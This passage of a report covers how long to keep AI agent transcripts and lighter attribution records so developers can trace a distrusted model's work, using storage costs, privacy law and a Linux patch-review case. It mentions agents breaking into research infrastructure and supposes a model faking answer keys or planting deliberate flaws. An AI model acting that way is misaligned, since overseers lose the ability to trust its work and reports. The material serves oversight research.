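| Glacier Deep Archive | 16 | 1,584 | About 12 hours |

The figures exclude charges for requests, transfers and retrieval. Retrieving 10 terabytes from Deep Archive costs about $200, according to Kanani, so retrieving all 1.6 petabytes would cost about $32,000, as much as storing them there for 20 months. Amazon also bills Deep Archive customers for at least 180 days of storage, so that tier makes little sense for logs that a developer deletes after a month.

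A year of standard storage for the smaller archive costs about $4,400. Having a language model read it once would cost an estimated $4 million, as calculated earlier, which is enough to store it for 900 years, so a company that can afford to monitor its agents can easily afford to keep the text.

Deduplication lets a developer keep the small archive without losing any information from the large one. The logging system saves each distinct message once, under its hash. It records each request as two hashes, one for the previous request and one for the message the new request adds. At 32 bytes per hash, 200 requests need about 13 kilobytes on top of the 1.6 megabytes of text. An investigator can rebuild exactly what the model received at every step, which the checks on token probabilities require. If the agent's software replaces the context with a summary partway through, the system has to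 start a new chain from the summary.

The same method saves space across runs, since thousands of them may share a system prompt or open the same file. But sharing complicates deletion, because the developer can erase a message only when no remaining log refers to it. Encrypting each run with its own key would simplify deletion but prevent this sharing, since identical messages would differ once encrypted.

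Compression reduces the archive further by replacing repeated patterns with shorter codes. It often shrinks ordinary text to a third of its size, which would bring 16 terabytes down to about 5. Compressed text has to be decompressed before it can be searched, so a developer might leave the index and the most recent logs uncompressed.

### What text estimates leave out

Images, file snapshots and datasets can take up far more space than the transcript. Ten screenshots of 500 kilobytes each take up three times as much space as the text. For 10 million runs, these screenshots would add 50 terabytes and cost roughly $1,100 a month at the standard rate.

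Unlike a transcript, snapshots preserve files that a script changed without displaying them. If a developer copies a 200-megabyte project folder after each of 50 edits, the copies take up 10 gigabytes, over 6,000 times as much as the transcript. Git avoids most of this duplication by storing an unchanged file only once, however many snapshots include it.

If R2's 50,000 training examples average 2 kilobytes each, the original set takes up 100 megabytes, and the 40,000 examples that N kept take up another 80. As long as the developer keeps the original set, it can replace the second copy with a list of one bit per example, set to 1 for "kept" and 0 for "dropped", which records N's selection in about 6 kilobytes.

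Model weights belong in the estimate too, because without them nobody can check whether M-1 wrote a text. A model with a trillion parameters stored at 2 bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, an eighth the size of the text archive. Keeping it in Deep Archive would cost about $2 a month, so price is a poor reason to delete the weights of a model that the developer has stopped trusting.

### What transcripts expose

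A transcript can contain things nobody intended to record. Anthropic warns users of Claude Code that anything passing through a tool goes into the transcript, including file contents, command output and pasted text. If a command prints a password, the transcript will include it, and Claude Code saves transcripts unencrypted on the user's computer.

Credentials are the most urgent danger because a thief can use them immediately. They are also the easiest to make harmless, because they can be set to expire. A password that expires after an hour is useless to someone who finds it in a two-year-old log. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) lists short-lived credentials among existing defenses. It also describes a further step that still needs research, in which a separate broker holds the long-lived secrets so that the agent never does.

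Personal data doesn't expire in this way. M might have opened a few answers in R1 to learn their format, and those could have included real user conversations. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) mentions financial records, health data, confidential business plans and proprietary research among the material its customers handle. A research company's own transcripts may contain less health data, but they could contain most of its unpublished research, including failed methods. A competitor would learn more from the transcripts than from the finished code.

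The logs also show how employees work. R1's log records when the engineer started the run and the exact wording of the request. Thousands of such logs could show when the engineer takes breaks, which questions they ask repeatedly and how often they correct an agent. Short attribution records don't entirely avoid this problem. In its announcement supporting Cursor's Agent Trace, Cognition proposes dashboards for managers that draw on records of who or what wrote each line. A developer that keeps logs to trace models would therefore need rules against using them to assess staff.

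### How often logs contain secrets

No good estimate exists of how many private agent logs contain working credentials or personal data. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* notes that researchers lack benchmarks for measuring leaks by coding agents under realistic conditions. The closest measurements come from public code and public posts.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cites 2024 data from the security company GitGuardian, which scanned 69.6 million public code repositories and found at least one secret in 4.61 percent of them. It also cites earlier research that found many leaked secrets still worked long after they were committed. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a later survey that counted 28.65 million newly leaked secrets on public GitHub in 2025. Of these, 24,008 were in configuration files for MCP, a standard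 for connecting agents to tools, and about 9 percent of those (2,117) were valid.

*Agents in the Wild* (2026) examined what agents wrote on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It found 572 strings shaped like API keys, the credentials that programs use to access a service, from 101 agents. Some of these may be made-up examples rather than working keys. One agent accounted for 8,118 of the 25,376 possible problems of all kinds, which suggests that a developer might keep a large share of secrets out of its logs by fixing a few badly configured agents.

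None of these rates applies directly to private logs. People have a reason to remove secrets before publishing code, but not when an agent prints a configuration file during a run, so the rate in private logs could well be higher. Even if only one log in a thousand contained a working credential, an archive of 10 million logs would include 10,000 such logs. Before deciding how long to keep its logs, a developer should measure its own rate by running a secret scanner on a random sample and checking the results by hand.

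### How long model providers keep data

Doubts about a model can arise long after a monitor has cleared its runs. If they were equally likely to arise at any time in the three years after R1, the developer would still have the log in about 3 percent of cases if it kept logs for 30 days, 17 percent if it kept them for six months and 67 percent if it kept them for two years.

The major providers' standard retention period for business customers is 30 days. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs, which can include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days by default. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives 30 days for inputs and outputs sent through its API, the interface that other companies' software uses. Anthropic's *Data usage* lists periods from 30 days to five years for Claude Code. Google Cloud keeps prompts and responses for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos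 5 for up to 30 days.

| Data | Retention period | Still there three years later? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 30 days | No |
| Agents, threads and files stored through OpenAI's API | Until the customer deletes them | Yes, unless deleted |
| Inputs and outputs sent through Anthropic's API | 30 days | No |
| The same, if Anthropic's classifiers flag a violation of its usage policy | Up to 2 years | No |
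| The classifiers' scores for such violations | Up to 7 years | Possibly |
| Claude Code data from consumers who allow its use for training | 5 years | Yes |
| Transcripts that Claude Code saves on the user's computer | 30 days by default | Only if the user changes the setting |

These periods have exceptions, mainly for legal duties and safety investigations. They apply to customers' data, not to the transcripts of OpenAI's or Anthropic's own research agents. OpenAI evidently keeps some of those transcripts well after its monitors have finished checking them, since it searched millions of past training and evaluation runs after the attack on Hugging Face.

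However, many organizations do research on rented models. If R1 had run on a rented model on May 12, the provider would normally have deleted the log by about June 11, and Claude Code would by default have deleted the copy on the engineer's computer around the same time. Claude Code deletes its file snapshots on the same schedule, and the folder that some sessions have for helper scripts and intermediate results lasts only as long as the transcript. To keep these records longer, the organization would have to make its own copies. Google's *Data logging and sharing* describes customer-owned logs for its Gemini models, which are separate from any logs that Google holds for abuse monitoring. Google turns on the customer-owned logs by default for some calls, including one common type in projects created since October 26, 2026.

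Recent changes in these terms show that monitoring sometimes needs a longer record than a single run. Until June 2026, some Anthropic customers could arrange for the company to keep none of their data, whichever model they used. Anthropic now requires data to be kept for 30 days for its most capable models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one will work, and that a monitor that sees one request at a time can miss the pattern. Anthropic's *Covered Models* adds that some eligible customers can temporarily keep the old arrangement, and that the company is introducing a way to store the monitoring data in cloud systems the customer controls.

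OpenAI is testing a similar system, in which the customer stores the content or holds the encryption keys. Automated monitors look for patterns across related interactions, and OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a suspected problem. The system could also suit lineage work, because a customer that holds its own logs can keep them as long as it likes. But OpenAI would need its customers' help to trace a withdrawn model's work through their projects.

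### What European law requires

Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an organization to keep data that identifies people only for as long as its purpose requires, but sets no fixed number of days or years. It also restricts organizations from using data for a purpose incompatible with the one they collected it for. An organization may keep data longer if it processes the data solely for archiving in the public interest, for scientific or historical research, or for statistics, and takes suitable precautions.

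These rules affect the argument for double use. Once the monitor has cleared R1, monitoring may no longer justify keeping the engineer's name and words. The developer then needs another purpose for keeping them, and the chance that they will turn out to be useful is a weak one. It would do better to state from the start that the logs will also be used to trace the work of models that later prove unreliable, set how long they will be kept for this, and tell the staff. It is less clear whether such tracing would qualify for the research exception.

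Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure in some situations. The engineer could demand deletion if, for example, the developer no longer needed the data or had lost its legal basis for keeping it. The developer could refuse to the extent that it needed the data for a legal duty or a legal claim, and in some cases for research that erasure would seriously impair. To comply, the developer would have to find every copy, which can be difficult. For example, Claude Code has a command that writes the program's memory to a file, including the full conversation and any credentials. According to Anthropic, neither the automatic cleanup nor the command for deleting a project's data removes that file.

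Erasure can also break a hash chain. The developer can avoid this by chaining hashes of the entries instead of the entries themselves. It can then delete the engineer's prompt, keep the prompt's hash and still show that nobody has altered the other entries.

The EU AI Act, by contrast, sets a minimum period for keeping logs, but only for high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, to help identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers (organizations that use the systems) to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* gives the same minimum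 for providers, which develop the systems.

The European Union postponed these duties in July 2026 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as toys.

Even then, they would probably not protect R1's log. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the Act excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as most research and testing before a product reaches the market. If a company later used classifier C to screen job applicants, it would have to keep C's operating logs, but not the log of the run in which M wrote a script that helped select C's training data. The Act also leaves the GDPR in force, so it gives developers no general permission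 to keep personal data longer than the GDPR allows.

### Reasons to delete early and reasons to wait

One argument for keeping logs only briefly is that the developer will never need most of them for an investigation, but any of them could leak. Limiting access reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. In 2024 Hugging Face disclosed unauthorized access to credentials that users had stored in its application hosting service. In July 2026 OpenAI's own agents broke into part of its research infrastructure, so a developer has to protect its logs from its own models as well as from outsiders. A court may also order a company to hand over any logs it has kept.

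Long retention could make the record less complete. An engineer who knows that the company will keep every question for five years may ask the embarrassing ones on a personal account that the company doesn't log. The logs also become less useful with time, because engineers retire models and rewrite code, and after three years there may be little left of score.py to trace.

However, deletion is permanent, and nobody could have known in May that R1 would matter more than thousands of similar runs. Better monitors may also find problems that earlier ones missed, but only in logs that still exist. Even after everyone has forgotten M's script, it will continue to affect new classifiers if the developer keeps training them on the 40,000 examples.

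The case for short retention is strongest for names, conversations and credentials. The facts that connect a file to a run and a run to a model take up little space and reveal much less, so they have the strongest case for long retention, and a developer can keep them for longer. Anthropic already does something similar with customers' conversations that its classifiers flag. It may keep the classifiers' scores for five years longer than the conversations.

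### Redaction and restricted access

Redaction removes sensitive passages and keeps the rest of the log. When Claude Code users agree to share a transcript with Anthropic after a survey, the software first removes API keys and tokens that match known patterns. It uploads the rest of the conversation unchanged, including source code and file contents. Software can recognize a key by its format, but a password mentioned in a sentence may have no set format. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) notes that existing detectors don't cover credentials in natural-language instructions or those that a program prints into the model's context.

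Some secrets will therefore remain. If 1 percent of 10 million logs contain a secret and the software finds 95 percent of those secrets, 5,000 logs still contain one.

Redaction can also damage the evidence. A scanner that removes every long random-looking string will also remove the commit identifiers and file hashes that an investigator needs for matching. If score.py contained a password and the software replaced it, the hash of the redacted text would no longer match the original file, so the developer should compute hashes before redacting. If each secret is replaced with its own label, such as "KEY-17", an investigator can still see where the same secret reappears. But rerunning the model on the altered text gives slightly different token probabilities, which may be enough to make the investigator confuse M-1 with M-2.

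Restricting access to logs can protect privacy without changing the text. Anthropic says that, by default, none of its staff can read the conversations it retains from its most capable models. A small group of approved reviewers can do so in certain cases, for example when an automated system flags a conversation, and a log they can't alter records every access. A developer could protect its research transcripts in the same way. It could also let a program answer narrow questions, such as which run wrote a file with a certain hash, without showing anyone the conversation.

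This is the best option for difficult investigations, since an approved reviewer can read everything. But the developer holds the data, so storage limits, erasure requests and court orders still apply. Destroying the key to R1's log is a quick way to delete every encrypted copy of it, but losing the key by accident has the same effect.

### Deleting the content and keeping a stub

The most drastic compromise is to delete the transcript and keep a stub, a short record that identifies the run, the model, the outputs and any parent runs (those that started the run or supplied its inputs). R1's stub might look like this:

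| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Run | R1, May 12, 09:00:00 to 09:06:30 |
| Model | M, with the hash of the checkpoint that answered each call |
| Parent runs | None |
| Files used | Hashes of the answer files that score.py loaded |
| Files written | score.py, with the hash of its 120 lines |

At one kilobyte each, 10 million stubs take up 10 gigabytes, which would cost about 23 cents a month to store at Amazon's standard rate. A stub is still personal data if it includes the engineer's account name or if only one person worked on the project. The developer should leave out such details unless it needs them.

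Because of the engineer's edit, the stubs for R1 and R2 would contain different hashes for score.py, so they wouldn't connect M's script to the training data. Git can make that connection only if its history still includes M's version.

A separate hash for each line would solve this. At 8 bytes per hash, the 120 lines need about a kilobyte, and 90 of the hashes would still match the edited file. However, somebody who obtained the stubs could hash millions of likely passwords or names and look for matches. Computing the hashes with a key prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

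Each compromise preserves different answers about R1:

| Question | Redacted log | Full log with restricted access | Stub only | Nothing kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which run and model wrote the original score.py? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if other records name them |
| Which lines of the edited script are M's? | Usually | Yes | With line hashes, or if Git has M's version | Only if other records identify them |
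| Was R1 one of M's runs? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Did R2 use M's script? | Yes, if R2's log survives | Yes, if R2's log survives | Yes, if both stubs survive and line hashes or Git connect the versions | Only if R2's log and Git connect them |
| Did the memo's claim appear in R1? | Usually | Yes | No | No |
| Can rerunning M confirm that it wrote the script? | Less reliably | Yes, if the weights survive | No | No |

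After the transcript is deleted, nobody can use it to correct the stub if the logging software made an error, such as recording the wrong model. The developer should therefore compare the stub with Git and the model server's records before deleting anything.

A developer might sensibly keep full logs under restricted access for six months and stubs for many years. If a run's output went into a training set, an evaluation or a released model, the developer could keep that run's full log for as long as the result is in use. If 1 percent of runs qualified, their text would take up only 160 gigabytes, and the developer would have a specific reason for keeping each log. This exception would come too late for outputs first used after the six months had passed. If N first used score.py eight months after R1, the developer would already have deleted R1's transcript, and only the stub would remain.

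## What full transcripts add to a short attribution record

A developer that keeps short attribution records and deletes the full transcripts has to decide in advance which facts it will need. How much of the log it needs to trace lineage depends on the question, and there are at least four kinds of record. The simplest is an author field, such as the name that Git stores with each commit. The others are an attribution record that links to a run, as in Cursor's Agent Trace format; a full transcript; and an instrumented provenance graph, like those that PROV-AGENT's software builds.

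| Question | Author field | Attribution record | Full transcript | Provenance graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who made score.py? | The engineer, unless the commit also lists M | M, in R1 | M, in R1, once the investigator finds the log | M, in R1 |
| What else did M make? | Commits that list M | Files that the recorder covered | Everything M wrote in logged runs, including conclusions | Outputs of instrumented tools |
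| What depends on score.py? | No answer | No answer | R2 and the 40,000 examples; C only with the training job's settings | R2, the examples and C, if the developer instrumented all the steps |
| Was M's part harmful? | No answer | Which lines to test | M's instructions and actions, and sometimes its reasons | How far a fault could have spread |

The author field gives the wrong answer to the first question because only the engineer committed the script.

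The last question has several parts that require different evidence. The developer can test whether score.py gives wrong scores without any record of the file's origin. An attribution record can then help show whether the fault is in M's 90 remaining lines or the engineer's 30. Only the transcript might show whether M introduced the fault deliberately. The developer can repair the damage without knowing this, but a deliberate flaw calls for a more thorough search because it may be designed to pass ordinary tests.

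### How Linux developers reviewed one university's work

Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, faced a similar problem in 2021. The Linux Foundation Technical Advisory Board's *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (2021) describes how, in August 2020, researchers at the university sent the developers patches (proposed changes) with deliberate flaws to study whether such flaws could get into open-source software. When people from the university sent more poor patches in April 2021, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, believed the experiment had resumed. He asked other developers to stop accepting the university's patches and began reviewing everything it had contributed.

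Kroah-Hartman could start with the author field alone, because every commit includes its author's email address and he could search for addresses ending in "umn.edu". The next day, he proposed his first set of reversals. According to LWN, a news site for Linux developers, it contained 190 that he considered easy. Another 68 patches needed individual attention, some because developers had already reversed or repaired them.

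The board published its results two weeks later, after developers had re-examined 435 commits.

| Result | Commits |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Incorrect and in need of fixing | 39 |
| Incorrect, but already fixed or reversed | 25 |
| No longer relevant, because developers had removed the code | 12 |
| Older than the research group, with no obvious problems | 9 |
| Incorrect, and removed at the author's request | 1 |

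About 80 percent of the commits were sound and 9 percent still needed fixing, but first impressions had been much worse. LWN quotes another developer, Romanovsky, who had looked at four accepted patches by one of the researchers and thought three of them added security holes. Kroah-Hartman took the earlier repairs as proof that the submissions were "almost universally wrong". An AI developer that has just lost trust in a model could also judge its work too harshly, especially if the developer starts with the outputs that caused the alarm.

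Removing every commit by these authors would have removed about nine sound commits for each one that needed fixing. Most of the sound commits were bug fixes, so the old bugs would have returned. Many of these bugs were leaks, in which the kernel fails to release something it has finished using. In the comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), one reader argued for reversing everything suspicious at once and restoring it only after a review. That would make sense if the suspected flaws were more dangerous than the bugs the patches had fixed, but nobody knew at the time whether they were. Ted Ts'o, a member of the board, explained in the same discussion that Kroah-Hartman dropped a proposed reversal whenever reviewers found the original commit valid.

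### What the author field could not show

The researchers sent the patches that started the affair from Gmail accounts under two false names, "George Acosta" and "James Bond", so a search for university addresses would have missed them. Kernel developers found these patches in public email discussions, which served much the same purpose as a transcript. The researchers later published the details.

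Other members of the group had used personal addresses or addresses at other universities, so the board's members did another set of reviews to cover them. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) pointed out that the board had still missed a visiting student, who had sent four patches from a Gmail account. A developer listing M's work could likewise miss some of it if an alias or a fallback model had hidden M's name.

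An author field can also be wrong by accident. The researchers said that one "James Bond" patch was a genuine attempt to fix a bug, sent from a computer they had set up with the false name for the experiment. The advisory board found this plausible because the bug appeared in one of the group's other papers.

The field doesn't record intent either. Of the five patches sent under false names, reviewers caught three invalid ones and ignored the "James Bond" fix. The fifth entered the kernel, but it was valid because its author had misunderstood the code and failed to introduce a flaw. Developers removed it anyway because of the false name, and it appears to be one of the 39 commits in the table. By the board's account, no deliberate flaw from the experiment had reached the kernel. Kees Cook (2021), who sent out the report, later wrote that the announcement of the reversals should have separated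 intentional flaws from unintentional ones. The board still wanted flawed patches removed, whatever their intent.

People had to read the code to find the flaws. The board thanked 85 developers, which works out at about five commits each. If M had carried out 200,000 runs, as in the earlier example, and each had left one artifact that was similarly hard to review, a group working at the same pace would need more than 17 years to review them all. A developer can use an author field to list the artifacts, but also needs a way to shorten a list that long.

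The kernel was also a favorable case because all the work was code in one shared history. Developers who repair an earlier commit often add a line that begins with "Fixes:" and gives that commit's identifier, so the reviewers could search for later repairs to the university's work. The staff memo in the running example has no such line, and if C's training data has an author field, it probably contains the name of whoever ran the job.

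### Questions that nobody planned for

A full transcript can shorten the list because the developer doesn't have to know in advance what it will look for. Suppose that two years after R1, tests reveal that M sometimes makes up an answer key when it can't find one. No designer of an attribution record would have included a field for this. But R1's transcript shows that M looked for a key at step 2 and includes the script M then wrote, so a reader could check where the correct answers came from.

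If M had made up a key in 2 percent of its 200,000 runs, a perfect search of the transcripts would leave 4,000 runs to check. Having a language model read all 200,000 transcripts would cost about $80,000 at the price assumed earlier. Without the transcripts, the developer would also have to check the output of the other 196,000 runs, which would take almost 33,000 hours at ten minutes each. A real search would miss some cases and wrongly flag others, but it could still save most of that work.

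Asking staff what their agents did is becoming less practical. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents write. So for many runs, no person may ever have known in detail what the agent did, and the transcript is the only account.

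The volume of transcripts limits how much use people can make of them. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. One of the company's monitoring systems flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reach a person. An investigator with a question about thousands of transcripts will have to rely on a model to read nearly all of them.

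### Whether the model led the work

A transcript can also show how much of the thinking was M's. An attribution record would credit M with 120 lines whether M invented the scoring rule or the engineer dictated it. If M only typed out the engineer's rule, the developer can concentrate on errors in the code, but if M chose the rule, the developer also has to ask whether the script measures honesty at all.

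Anthropic tried to measure this difference across its own research in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. It used a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Mint describes the two most relevant levels, AL3 and AL4. At AL3, the AI "collaborates" and may do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

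By this measure, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. AI collaborated or led in more than 90 percent of the work, and none reached AL5. R1 looks like AL4, because the engineer gave M a short instruction and M did the rest.

Anthropic based the ratings on internal work records, including Slack messages and other documents. This weakens the case for relying on transcripts alone. R1's transcript starts with the first prompt. If the engineer and a colleague had worked out the scoring rule on Slack the day before and put it in the project folder, M might appear to have led work that people had designed. An investigator would also need the Slack conversation, and keeping it raises the same privacy problems as keeping the transcript.

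Outsiders cannot easily check the ratings, because Anthropic made them with its own models and the underlying messages and documents are internal. The company plans to let outside evaluators monitor measures like this one from inside. METR had a high level of access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined the related question of how much AI speeds up the company's research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The 26 percent is therefore best treated as the company's own estimate.

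Surveys don't seem to be a good substitute for records. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, concluded that a survey of how staff used a model provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its reasons included the sample size, the survey's framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

### Why short records are more likely to survive

The Linux reviewers could include commits from as early as 2016, five years before the affair, because Git stores the author's address in each commit and every full copy of the history includes it. Nobody had to renew funding for that record or justify keeping it each year. If the reviewers had relied on transcripts that were deleted after 30 days, they would have had almost no records to examine.

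A short record can also be organized around the artifact, which is usually where an investigator starts. Bernstein's *Artifact lineage trail* documents a system of this kind, in software for running coding agents. Whenever an agent edits a file with the usual editing tools, the software writes a record with these contents:

- the file's path and hash, and the range of lines or bytes;
- references to the files the agent had read;
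- the agent, the run and the model;
- a hash of the prompt, the time, the number of tokens and the cost.

To find out where line 42 of score.py came from, a user would enter the file name and line number. The software then traces the line back to the prompt that produced it, the input files, and whatever produced those. Bernstein already had a chronological audit log, but it could establish only that an agent wrote a file at a certain time. The new records bring together everything behind one file. They also contain much less private text than a transcript because they include a hash of the prompt instead of the prompt.

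The records cover one run at a time, so a user who wants to connect R1 to R2 has to export and join both sets. The engineer's edit would make joining them harder by changing the file's hash. A file that a script writes, such as kept.csv in R2, may have no record because the agent didn't save it with an editing tool.

Bernstein, like other instrumentation, can't create records for files that agents wrote before someone turned the feature on. Amplifying (2026), which tracks the use of coding agents, reports that Cursor marked almost none of its commits before February 2026, then roughly a million a month during the spring. Anyone looking for Cursor's earlier work has to find it some other way. A developer that has just started writing attribution records should therefore keep its older transcripts until it has extracted the same facts from them.

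### Combining a permanent record with a temporary transcript

Suppose the developer adopts the compromise suggested earlier, keeping transcripts for 180 days and short records permanently. M carries out its 200,000 runs at a steady rate over two years, and the developer stops trusting M on the last day. The developer would have short records for all the runs but transcripts for only about a quarter of them, or 49,000. R1 took place early, so its transcript would have been deleted.

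The developer can still answer the questions about R1 that a stub covers, but it can't tell whether M chose the scoring rule or made up an answer key.

The first step is to stop deleting M's remaining transcripts, about 270 of which expire every day. Having both kinds of record helps here because the short records identify M's transcripts. A developer without such an index might have to suspend all deletion while it searched for M's runs.

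The surviving transcripts can also help the developer decide which older files to check when their transcripts have expired. If M made up an answer key in 2 percent of its recent runs, the developer has reason to expect a similar rate in the older ones and can start with files that compare answers with a key. The estimate could be wrong if engineers switched from M-1 to M-2 between the older and recent runs, or began giving M different work.

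A random sample would be more reliable. If the developer had permanently kept 1 percent of all transcripts, chosen at random when the runs ended, it would have about 2,000 of M's from the whole two years. Such a sample takes up little space, though it would need the same restricted access as other transcripts. A fault that appeared in one run in 200 would almost certainly appear in the sample, probably about ten times. A fault that appeared in one run in 10,000 would have an 82 percent chance of not appearing at all.

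The developer can save some other answers before a transcript expires. Besides summarizing R1's conclusions, the monitor could rate whether M led or assisted and explain the rating in a sentence. Nobody could check that rating after the transcript expires, so the record should name the model that gave it. If M was the monitor, the rating would be suspect too.

The short record should also include the transcript's expiry date and a hash of its contents. Without the date, an investigator who finds a dead link can't tell whether the transcript expired on schedule or someone removed it. If the engineer has a copy, the hash can confirm that it matches the original.
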